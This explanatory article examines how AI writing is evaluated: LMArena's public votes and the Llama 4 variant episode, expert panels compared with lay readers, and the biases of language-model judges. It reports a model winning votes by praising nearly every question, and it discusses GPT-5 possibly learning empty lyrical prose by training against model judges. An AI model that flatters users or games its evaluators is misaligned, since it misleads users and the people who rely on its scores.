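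Meta told the news site TechCrunch that the entry was a "chat optimized version we experimented with" and that it also did well on LMArena. Heise took a less charitable view in an article headlined *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but someone reading a launch announcement would naturally assume that the score belonged to the product, and even a careful reader like Willison missed the disclosure.

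The episode also gives some idea of what voters reward. When LMArena applied style control, its statistical correction for length and formatting, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. That was still above the released version, so length and formatting were probably not its only advantages. Tone may have been another, since style control doesn't measure it. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, complained that nearly every answer from the experimental model opened by praising the question. That is one person's impression, though anyone could check it against the battles LMArena published.

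### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from Arena's prompts and votes. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends it, while one that relies on another company's servers may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

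LMArena objected to an early figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Most of the disagreement was about definitions, because the lower figure counted only fully open-source models and left out open-weight ones such as Llama. The paper's later estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

The shares are unequal partly because some companies enter more models and partly because Arena shows some models more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the battles that the researchers sampled, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a smaller company. These figures are inflated because each is the highest of many small daily samples, but that alone can't explain a tenfold difference. LMArena acknowledged that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This doesn't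 bias the scores directly, because the calculation corrects for how often each model appears, but it does give the leading companies more material to train on.

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% improvement cited in the paper's abstract.

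LMArena correctly replied that an experiment without human voters can't show a 112% gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues defend their use of Arena-Hard by pointing out that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. The experiment does show that the improvement was narrow. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the version trained on the most Arena data scored 65.9%, against 66.5% for the version trained on none.

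Training on old prompts helps partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Models that disappear

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired in spring 2025, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This was true of 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, a fairly modest difference. The stronger complaint is that LMArena cut back models' appearances without notice, and LMArena accepted that complaint.

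The researchers used a simulation to show how retiring a model can distort a ranking. Four models fight 2,000 battles, mostly on one kind of task in the first half and mostly on another in the second. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. If D is retired halfway through, its early defeats still count, but it misses the later battles, where it would do better. Its removal completely changes the final order of the four models. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation can't measure how far any real ranking has moved. But the mix of prompts on Arena does change. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

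### What Arena changed

Arena has adopted several of the proposed reforms. It has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a new model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends this to any model that its developer tested anonymously, and keeps the score preliminary until enough votes have arrived after release. This addresses the part of a score that comes from luck.

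Another rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. A company that wants a leaderboard score shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Arena has not agreed to publish the results of private tests, saying it "makes no sense to show scores for pre-release models", according to TechCrunch. The policy still sets no fixed limit on variants, so a company can test thirty and release one. Singh and colleagues also asked companies to disclose how many variants they had tested. Even without the private scores, that number would let readers estimate how much of a launch score might be luck.

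### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without private testing, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues from MIT and IBM studied a public set of 57,477 Arena votes. Removing two of them, about 0.003%, swapped the top two models, both early versions of GPT-4.

To find those votes, the researchers estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, because testing all of the about 1.65 billion possible pairs would require a new calculation of the scores for each. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly, so every change of leader they report is real, though the method may miss others.

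In both of the decisive votes, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. An unexpected result affects a Bradley–Terry score more than an expected one. Even so, removing one such defeat from a model with 5,000 battles raises its score by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Two votes could change the leader only because the models were a fraction of a point apart, which in practice is a tie.

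The result is therefore more evidence of near-ties than of a broken ranking. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, and the leader stayed first in 77. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team, but few people would conclude that basketball results are meaningless.

Arena's confidence intervals help prevent people from reading too much into such small gaps, but they don't remove the problem. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by whether their intervals overlapped, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. Any cut-off has this weakness, since some intervals only just overlap.

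The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was much sturdier. In the version judged by experts, changing the leader took removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the carefully designed questions explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because changing the leader in the version judged by a language model still took removing 1.67% of the votes, far more than in any of the arenas. A simpler reason may be that MT-bench compared only six models, and its leader, GPT-4, was probably well ahead of Claude v1 in second place. The researchers found that rankings are generally harder to change when the scores are further apart.

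These votes are old, and Arena has since collected millions more, so each vote now has less influence. But the leading models are still nearly tied.

### Do voters skim?

Superficial judging by voters would be a more serious problem than noisy scores, because more votes won't correct a shared bias. The Birchtree blog post *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* compares arena votes to the Pepsi taste tests, in which people tended to choose the sweeter drink after a single sip. Voters may similarly prefer a friendly or neatly formatted answer to one that is more useful in the long run.

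Careless voting does limited damage on its own. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, which moved two models by up to five places. A shift of that size matters near the top, but random votes mainly pull all the scores closer together, without favouring any particular kind of answer. Deliberate cheating is more efficient. Huang and colleagues also cite a study which found that a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top ranks. Arena limits votes per internet address to make this harder.

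If voters share a taste for a certain manner of answering, that would do the ranking more harm. The evidence for such a taste is clearest for length, which style control can correct for. The effects of confidence and flattery are harder to assess because style control doesn't measure them. A model therefore keeps any votes it wins by sounding sure of itself or flattering the voter.

There is also evidence that voters notice substance. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's voters agreed well with expert raters in 2024. Arena's high correlation with Arena-Hard is weaker evidence, because Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena and its model judge may share the voters' preferences. Large gaps in the ranking are also believable, since small old models with a pleasant style don't sit near the top, as they should if style were all that counted.

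The voters and their prompts are still an unusual sample. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among Arena's users. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site's limit on prompt length also kept out some long documents. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on evaluations that keep some of their data private, warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

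LMArena has responded, as quoted by The Decoder, that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is convincing if people would later still want what they voted for, as is often the case with quick factual questions. But the user who needs a letter for Maria has to vote before Maria has read either one, and could easily choose a letter that makes the sender feel thoughtful even if it is the wrong one to send.

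Voters are probably better at telling a strong model from a weak one than at choosing between two strong ones. When two top-ten models are compared, both answers are usually correct and complete, so much of the remaining difference is in style.

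## Do expert panels judge creative work better than the public?

Anyone can vote in an arena, and many voters decide quickly, so researchers who want slower, better-informed judgments often use expert panels. But panels and the public sometimes have opposite preferences, and expertise alone doesn't settle whose preference should count.

### Judging creativity without defining it

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the Consensual Assessment Technique, now the most common way to judge how creative a piece of work is. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) write in *Art or Artifice?* that it is based on the principle that the most valid measure of creativity in any field is the collective judgment of experts in that field.

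Suppose a researcher asks five published essayists to rate twenty condolence letters, each working alone. She doesn't tell them what creativity means or what to look for. They score the letters against one another rather than against the best letters ever written, so a high score means only that a letter stands out among these twenty. She then checks whether the essayists agree, because the average of their scores is a usable measurement only if they do.

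Agreement depends partly on how many judges she averages. If the scores of any two judges have a correlation of r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between a panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size and kind. Two experts whose scores correlate at 0.70 have a reliability of 0.82, and so do fourteen ordinary readers whose scores correlate at only 0.25. A large enough group of amateurs can therefore be as consistent as a pair of experts.

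High agreement among panelists suggests that a similar panel would give similar scores. It doesn't show that the panel is right, or that a different kind of panel would agree. For example, five essayists who studied with the same teacher may agree because they share her dislike of metaphors.

### Sixty models and sixty people

A 2025 experiment shows how much two groups of judges can disagree even when each group is consistent. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. The people were UK residents, not professional writers. The researchers used four sets of words and had 431 stories after removing those that were too short or too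 long.

The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, who rated all 431 stories. A separate group of 96 non-experts rated 273 of the stories, and each of those stories received five ratings. Three language models also rated all 431. The table shows the average creativity scores out of 5.

| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 3.58 | 2.33 |
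| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts' gap of 1.25 points is nearly twice the typical spread of scores within either set of stories, and the non-experts' gap is almost as large in the opposite direction. The three model judges agreed with one another at least as closely as the two experts did, but of all the groups they differed most from the experts.

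The researchers also measured the stories automatically, mostly with software that estimates how close two pieces of text are in meaning. By these measures, people's stories were more novel and varied, and their meaning shifted more from sentence to sentence, which the researchers treat as a sign of surprise. The models' stories were longer and had more different words and more complicated sentences. The experts' ratings broadly matched the measures of creativity, while the other judges' ratings rose with the number of different words.

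The match was mainly due to one measure, though. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed from the others written with the same three words. Surprise had a much smaller effect, and novelty had none once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

This suggests that some of what looks like expertise in the experts' verdict may come from having read more stories. The models repeated themselves a lot, using the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times in their stories. The experts read all 431 stories and could have tired of the repetition, while each non-expert read only about 14.

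The experts also guessed correctly 94% of the time whether a person or a model had written a story, so their ratings weren't blind in practice, and knowing the author can change a rating. The non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time but still gave the models' stories higher scores. When they explained how they told the two apart, they described the human stories as "more enjoyable" and complained about the models' pointless adjectives. Many of them may have taken "creative" to mean elaborate or fantastical, but that wouldn't explain why they also rated the models' stories as more effective.

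The models were from 2024 or earlier, and some were tiny, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models write. The finding that the judges disagreed should stay relevant for longer.

### Professional writers as judges

AI did badly in early tests with professional writers. For *Art or Artifice?*, experts devised 14 yes-or-no tests of a short story, based on the long-established Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. Ten experts then applied them to 48 stories. Stories by professionals passed 84.7% of the tests, while stories by 2023 models passed between 9% and 30%.

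A later experiment is more useful for comparing experts with the public, because both groups judged the same texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers imitated 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual professional degree in creative writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, got the same instructions as the writers and the same 20 sample passages from each author. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each.

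The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages without labels, never including their own work. So did 516 college-educated general readers. The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If p is the share of judgments that favoured the AI passage, their ratio is

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

When experts judged writing quality, they chose the prompted models' passages about 27% of the time, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.13. The table shows all the results as percentages, converted in the same way.

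| Share choosing the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was only prompted, experts and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. After it was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its passages, but general readers did so by a wider margin.

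*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a higher figure for the experts' original preference, with human writing winning 82.7% of the pairs. The figure is higher because it counts majority verdicts, which make a panel's preference look stronger than its members' individual preferences. If each of three readers has a 73.5% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two of them will choose it about 83% of the time.

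The experts' preference changed, apparently in part because fine-tuning removed the habits they disliked. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were much less likely to choose those with high detection scores, while the scores seemed to make little difference to general readers. Clichés explained only about 16% of the link between detection scores and the experts' choices.

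The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On writing quality, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. For the fine-tuned passages, the experts mostly picked the same winner in each pair, but that winner was sometimes the AI passage and sometimes the human one, so their overall preference was only 58% to 42%.

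Experts and lay judges also gave different written reasons for their choices. In a version of the experiment with 131 lay judges, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view and whether an image served the theme. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long".

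But experts can judge writing by the same standard as the public. In later interviews, 21 of the writers reread AI passages that judges had preferred, including some the writers had chosen themselves. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability", which was also the lay judges' main standard. Another was "pretty horrified" to learn that AI had written the passages, and several no longer trusted their own taste.

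The experiment is limited as a contest between people and AI because the writers were imitating someone else's voice, and writing a good 450-word passage is very different from writing a good novel. It is stronger as a comparison of judges, and a much larger public test is consistent with its findings. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's.

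### Hemingway-bench

Expert panels can also rank current models, as they do in Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* for creative, business and everyday writing. The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors from the company's own platform, chosen for their record on earlier writing and evaluation tasks. The prompts range from ordinary requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, to deliberately hard ones, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

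Judges compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They score each answer overall and on eight qualities, including coherence, humour and whether it meets needs the user only implied. The launch results used more than 5,000 comparisons. Surge AI publishes an overall score for each model with a margin of error.

Surge AI sells human evaluation data to AI companies, so it benefits if they believe that public votes are unreliable. It makes the familiar complaint that arena voters skim, often spending only a few seconds on a comparison. It supports this with examples rather than measurements, but some of the examples are good. In one story, a character sits in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair.

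Claude Fable 5 leads the current ranking of 35 models with 1,118 points, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075. The next seven models are within 22 points of Gemini 3.6 Flash, and their margins overlap, so their order is uncertain. The ranking doesn't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The table therefore compares ten models that also appear in Arena's creative writing ranking of November 2026, though some entries use different settings.

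| Model | Place with expert writers (of 35) | Place with public voters (of 425) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 145 |
| Qwen3-Max | 31 | 126 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 | 237 |

If these ten models are renumbered from 1 to 10 on each list, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that public voters can recognise good writing. But much of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the top six, the correlation is only 0.54.

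The experts and the public disagree most clearly about Gemini 3 Flash. The expert writers put it well above Claude Opus 4.5, with margins of error that don't overlap, while Arena's voters put it two places below. The experts' closer reading could explain this, but so could the prompts, since Hemingway-bench includes business emails and Arena's creative category isn't meant to.

Both rankings are imprecise for models with few judgments. In March 2026, the leader of Arena's creative writing ranking had only 1,144 votes and a margin of error of ±18 points. Claude Fable 5's margin of error on Hemingway-bench is ±21.

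### Experts grading professional work

Expertise should matter more when a text has a practical purpose. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. People from the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's. The files were unlabeled, but graders could sometimes guess the source. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

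Each comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than an arena vote, but two experts still agreed only 71% of the time. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, that is a kappa of 0.42, almost the same as the MFA-trained readers' 0.41 for the prompted passages. Professional graders have more facts to check than readers of fiction, but they also have to weigh accuracy against layout, style and relevance.

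Patwardhan and colleagues also asked more experts to review tasks on which GPT-5, a 2025 model, had lost to the human. In about 23% of these new ratings, the experts judged the model's work to be better. In around 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic. Most often, they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. A panel that only picked winners would have counted both acceptable and catastrophic work as losses, without distinguishing between them.

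### Objections to expert panels

Many panels are very small. The story experiment had two expert raters, and three MFA-trained readers judged each pair of imitations. Two different raters might have found a gap much smaller than 1.25 points between the human and machine stories, even if the original two agreed closely.

Hiring more experts is expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $7.50 per judgment of writing quality. GDPval's graders made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 comparisons over 220 tasks. At an hour each, those comparisons add up to about a year of full-time work to test one model. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that human grading can't keep up when companies release new models nearly every week. They still use the Torrance-style story tests, but with language models as judges, which they first checked against human ratings.

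Experts may also agree because they learned the same rules. The 28 writers all lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35, and mostly came from a few leading programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how such programmes moved from teaching "Show, don't tell" to "Find your voice". A panel trained in 1950 might have marked the same passages differently. Shared training can help people notice real flaws, but it can also lead them to judge writing by the fashion of their time.

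The intended audience also matters, because most writing is for people who have never taken a fiction workshop. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) added non-experts to Amabile's method because AI text reaches such a varied audience. It reached a much more favourable conclusion about AI stories than *Art or Artifice?* did, but its stories were also much shorter, so the choice of judges may not be the only reason for the difference.

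This objection is decisive for some purposes. If a publisher wants to know which thriller the public will enjoy, it should measure the public's enjoyment, which an expert can only predict. But a literary magazine looking for work unlike any of its other submissions needs a judge who has read them.

### Careless readers and different readers

When an expert and an ordinary reader disagree, one way to find out why is to show the reader what the expert noticed and ask again. If the reader now agrees with the expert, they probably weren't reading carefully enough the first time.

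In an example from Surge AI, a mother asks for a message telling her partner that she is leaving and the children will stay with him. One model's draft promises that he will still get plenty of time with them, as if she were taking them. A voter who liked the draft's tidy headings would probably reject it after noticing that line. The same goes for the missing chair in the diner and the invented dance in the letter to Maria. Experts judge errors like these better than hurried voters do, and so does any ordinary reader who takes the time.

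A reader who hates Wallace's long sentences might judge an imitation more faithful after learning that Wallace really wrote that way, but won't enjoy the sentences more. When readers keep the same preference after hearing the explanation, they want something else from the text and aren't making a mistake.

Clichés are harder to classify. A reader who has seen fourteen AI stories may enjoy a phrase that tires anyone who has read 431. If told how common the phrase is, the first reader might stop liking it, or might reasonably not care. An editor has to care, because the magazine's subscribers will see the phrase again next month. A published essayist would probably cut the image of grief as a tide from Maria's letter for the same reason, but Maria will read only one of these letters and may never have seen the image before.

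## Can a language model judge open-ended work?

A language model can compare two letters to Maria in seconds, while the professional graders in GDPval needed about an hour per comparison. Many researchers therefore use model judges when they have thousands of texts to assess.

Using language models as judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on general chat more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But general chat includes mathematics, coding and factual questions, where a clear mistake often decides which answer is better. For creative work, agreement is usually lower and sometimes close to chance.

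### Three ways to build a judge

One design scores each text separately against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the letter to Maria, the rubric might ask whether the letter offers condolences, keeps to facts the user supplied, is short, and assumes nothing about her religion. The judge reads the request, the rubric and one letter, and scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1. Letter A invents the dance, so it gets 0 for keeping to the facts and 1 on the other items, an average of 0.75. Letter B is long and says her father is at peace, so it might get 0.5 for length, 0 for assuming nothing about religion, and 1 on the other two, an average of about 0.63.

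A checklist can't say much about craft, so researchers usually add broader scores. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, the judge also rated each story from 1 to 5 on qualities such as structure and originality. The study then combined the checklist average A with the structure score S:

combined score = A × (S − 1) / 4

A story that meets every requirement but has no coherent structure (S = 1) gets zero.

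A model can score the same text differently on different runs, so some researchers average the scores from several runs. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score science fiction stories three times each on five criteria, including character depth and world-building. Averaging doesn't help if the model overrates ornate prose every time.

Another design is pairwise comparison. The judge reads the request and both letters, then picks one. Researchers repeat the comparison in a fresh conversation with the letters in the opposite order, because many models tend to favour either the first text or the second. A letter that wins both times wins the comparison. If the judge picks the same position both times, researchers count a tie or half a win for each letter.

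The third design is a reward model, which learns from human choices instead of following written instructions. Developers usually start with an ordinary language model and change it so that it outputs a single number, r, for each text. They then show it thousands of pairs in which people have already picked a winner. The model predicts each choice with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the strengths belong to texts and not to competing models:

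P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If letter A scores 1.2 and letter B scores 0.7, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 62%. If the reader chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The adjustment is larger than if the reader had chosen A, because the prediction was further off. After training on enough pairs, the model can score texts that nobody has compared. Some newer reward models write out a verdict instead of producing a number.

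### Learning from Reddit

In *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit and tested them on another 2,480. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with Reddit's readers on 73% of the test pairs, while the number-producing and verdict-writing reward models both reached 78%. With this many pairs, each figure has a margin of error of less than two points, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The trained models also matched people's preferences better than the untrained ones did in an online study of newly generated stories.

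How much the 78% figure tells us depends on what upvotes measure. An upvote records that someone came across a story and liked it enough to click. Stories that readers like presumably collect more upvotes, but so do stories that more people see, for example because the writer posted early. Most readers also weren't comparing two particular stories. Upvote totals are therefore reasonable evidence of what one forum's readers like, but weaker evidence of what an editor would publish. A model trained on them will learn the forum's tastes along with anything it learns about craft.

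Nobody could reach 100% on such a test, because another group of Reddit readers would sometimes pick the other story. Without knowing how often that would happen, it is hard to tell whether 78% is close to the best possible score or well below it.

### Agreement on instructions, disagreement on quality

Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* tested whether models write better stories when they get all the requirements at once or a few at a time. In a side study of 30 blinded pairs of stories, a person and a model judge each chose which story followed instructions better and which was better written.

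On following instructions, the judge and the human raters agreed on 63% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.544. On writing quality they agreed on only 40%, with a kappa of 0.078, barely above chance. Because the form allowed ties, the 40% isn't worse than guessing. Yet the judge's verdicts on quality were fairly stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the stories, it gave the same verdict 83% of the time on quality and 77% of the time on instructions.

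With only thirty pairs, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 25% to 58% for quality and from 46% to 78% for instructions, so chance could explain the difference. Each pair also had only one human rater, who may have had unusual taste. The model judge did better in the same study's larger comparison, in which three people rated 100 stories. Its scores had correlations with their average ratings of between 0.44 (for originality) and 0.63 (for structure). The three raters agreed so little that even an excellent judge couldn't have come close to 1. Comparing the judge with the average of several readers was probably a fairer test than comparing it with one reader at a time.

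A judge can also be biased for or against a whole category of text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five AI models. Human raters and a model judge scored the stories on 11 qualities without being told which were by AI. The table shows the average scores, out of 5, for five of those qualities.

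| Quality | People rating human stories | People rating AI stories | Model rating human stories | Model rating AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The human ratings showed a statistically clear difference on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of AI. The model judge rated the AI stories clearly higher on all 11. It gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5 for creativity and for five other qualities, so it couldn't have ranked the five AI models on those six.

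The judge wasn't much better at ranking the human stories. Its rankings correlated with people's at 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The judge seems to have treated detailed stories as creative, since its creativity scores followed elaboration more closely than any other quality. People's creativity scores were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise.

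Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found a similar pattern in 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. Across seven model judges, the average correlation with human ratings was about 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. Some of the difficulty may come from models being trained on far less Persian than English.

Language models also have trouble judging longer texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which is built from six collections of long texts, including research reports and medical reviews. Its creative writing pairs come from *Beyond Correctness* and differ in style and originality but not in obvious errors. The judges averaged 57.8% on these pairs, and the best result was 63.9%. Both are much lower than the 73% on *LitBench*, partly because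 *LitBench*'s pairs of Reddit stories can differ in ways that are easier to spot. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Position bias

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure, because only the order of the texts changes. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of each pair of creative texts and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. The table shows seven of their judges. The last column follows from the other two, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order is right in one order and wrong in the other.

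| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the verdict held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 51% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43% | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21% | 64% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18% | 59% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 56% | 57% |

Judging each pair in both orders stops position from deciding the winner, but it doesn't make the model better at identifying the stronger work. Kimi K2.6 rarely changed its verdict when the order was swapped, yet it was right only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of pairs but was right on 72% of the rest. A researcher could use DeepSeek's verdicts where they stayed the same and pay people to judge the other pairs.

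### Length bias

A researcher can measure a judge's length bias by padding a text with sentences that add nothing and checking whether its score rises. Another way is to compare how often the judge and human readers choose the longer text in the same pairs. Padding isolates the effect of length better, because a naturally longer text may also contain more of value.

An example from LongJudgeBench shows how length can inflate a model judge's score. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of the molecules is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with the direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

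Length limits are a simple remedy, since they leave no room for padding. Researchers can also adjust scores statistically, as Arena does with style control. But long texts aren't always harder to judge. On the creative pairs in LongJudgeBench, accuracy didn't fall as texts got longer, and for some judges it rose.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is harder to isolate, because a judge's own text may actually be better. Human ratings of the same texts provide a baseline. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the model judge rated AI stories 0.70 points higher than human ones for novelty, while people rated them 0.15 points higher. The 0.55-point difference is a rough estimate of the judge's bias. It measures a preference for AI writing in general, because the stories came from five models. To find a preference for a model's own writing, researchers need several judges and several writers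 to check whether each judge rates its own model's writing unusually highly.

Hiding the author's name doesn't solve this, since the judge in that study never saw one. Familiarity may be part of the explanation. The judge tended to give higher scores on every quality, even originality and surprise, to stories with lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's wording is to a model. An unusual human story may therefore score lower on originality because its wording is unexpected to a model.

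Using several judges from different companies should help if their biases differ. But the five judging set-ups in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* all showed the same preference, which readers didn't share. Modarres and colleagues found no consistent improvement from a majority vote between Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, a debate between models, or examples of human scores in the prompt.

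Detailed rubrics help language models judge some kinds of work. On one set of research reports in LongJudgeBench, rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. On creative writing, they improved only one of eight judge set-ups, GPT-5.2, which rose from 53% to 57%. It is fairly easy to list what a research report must cover, but much harder to list what makes a literary image fresh. Where no such list exists, the most dependable check is to have people judge a sample of the same texts.

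### GPT-5 and literary nonsense

These weaknesses attracted attention in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The model earned a top score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a leaderboard that uses a language model to judge stories. Christoph Heilig, a German scholar who studies narrative, read GPT-5's fiction and found images that sounded literary but made no sense. He then gave similar incoherent prose to language models, and they praised it.

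A condolence letter might say that grief is "a tide that folds its own salt into the hour". A language model judge may score the line highly if it has learned to associate poetic rhythm and unexpected verbs with good writing. Most readers would ask how a tide folds salt, and wonder why anyone would send the line to someone who is grieving.

Heilig suspected that GPT-5 had learned this style by training against model judges. That is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training, and a model could also learn to write lyrical but empty prose from human writing. His tests are good evidence that model judges can mistake nonsense for style. They don't show how often this happened on EQ-Bench, where GPT-5 may have earned much of its score with coherent stories. A 2026 study by Tutone and colleagues didn't repeat his tests, but its results fit his complaint, because its judge also rewarded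 AI prose far more than people did.

### Training a model to please a judge

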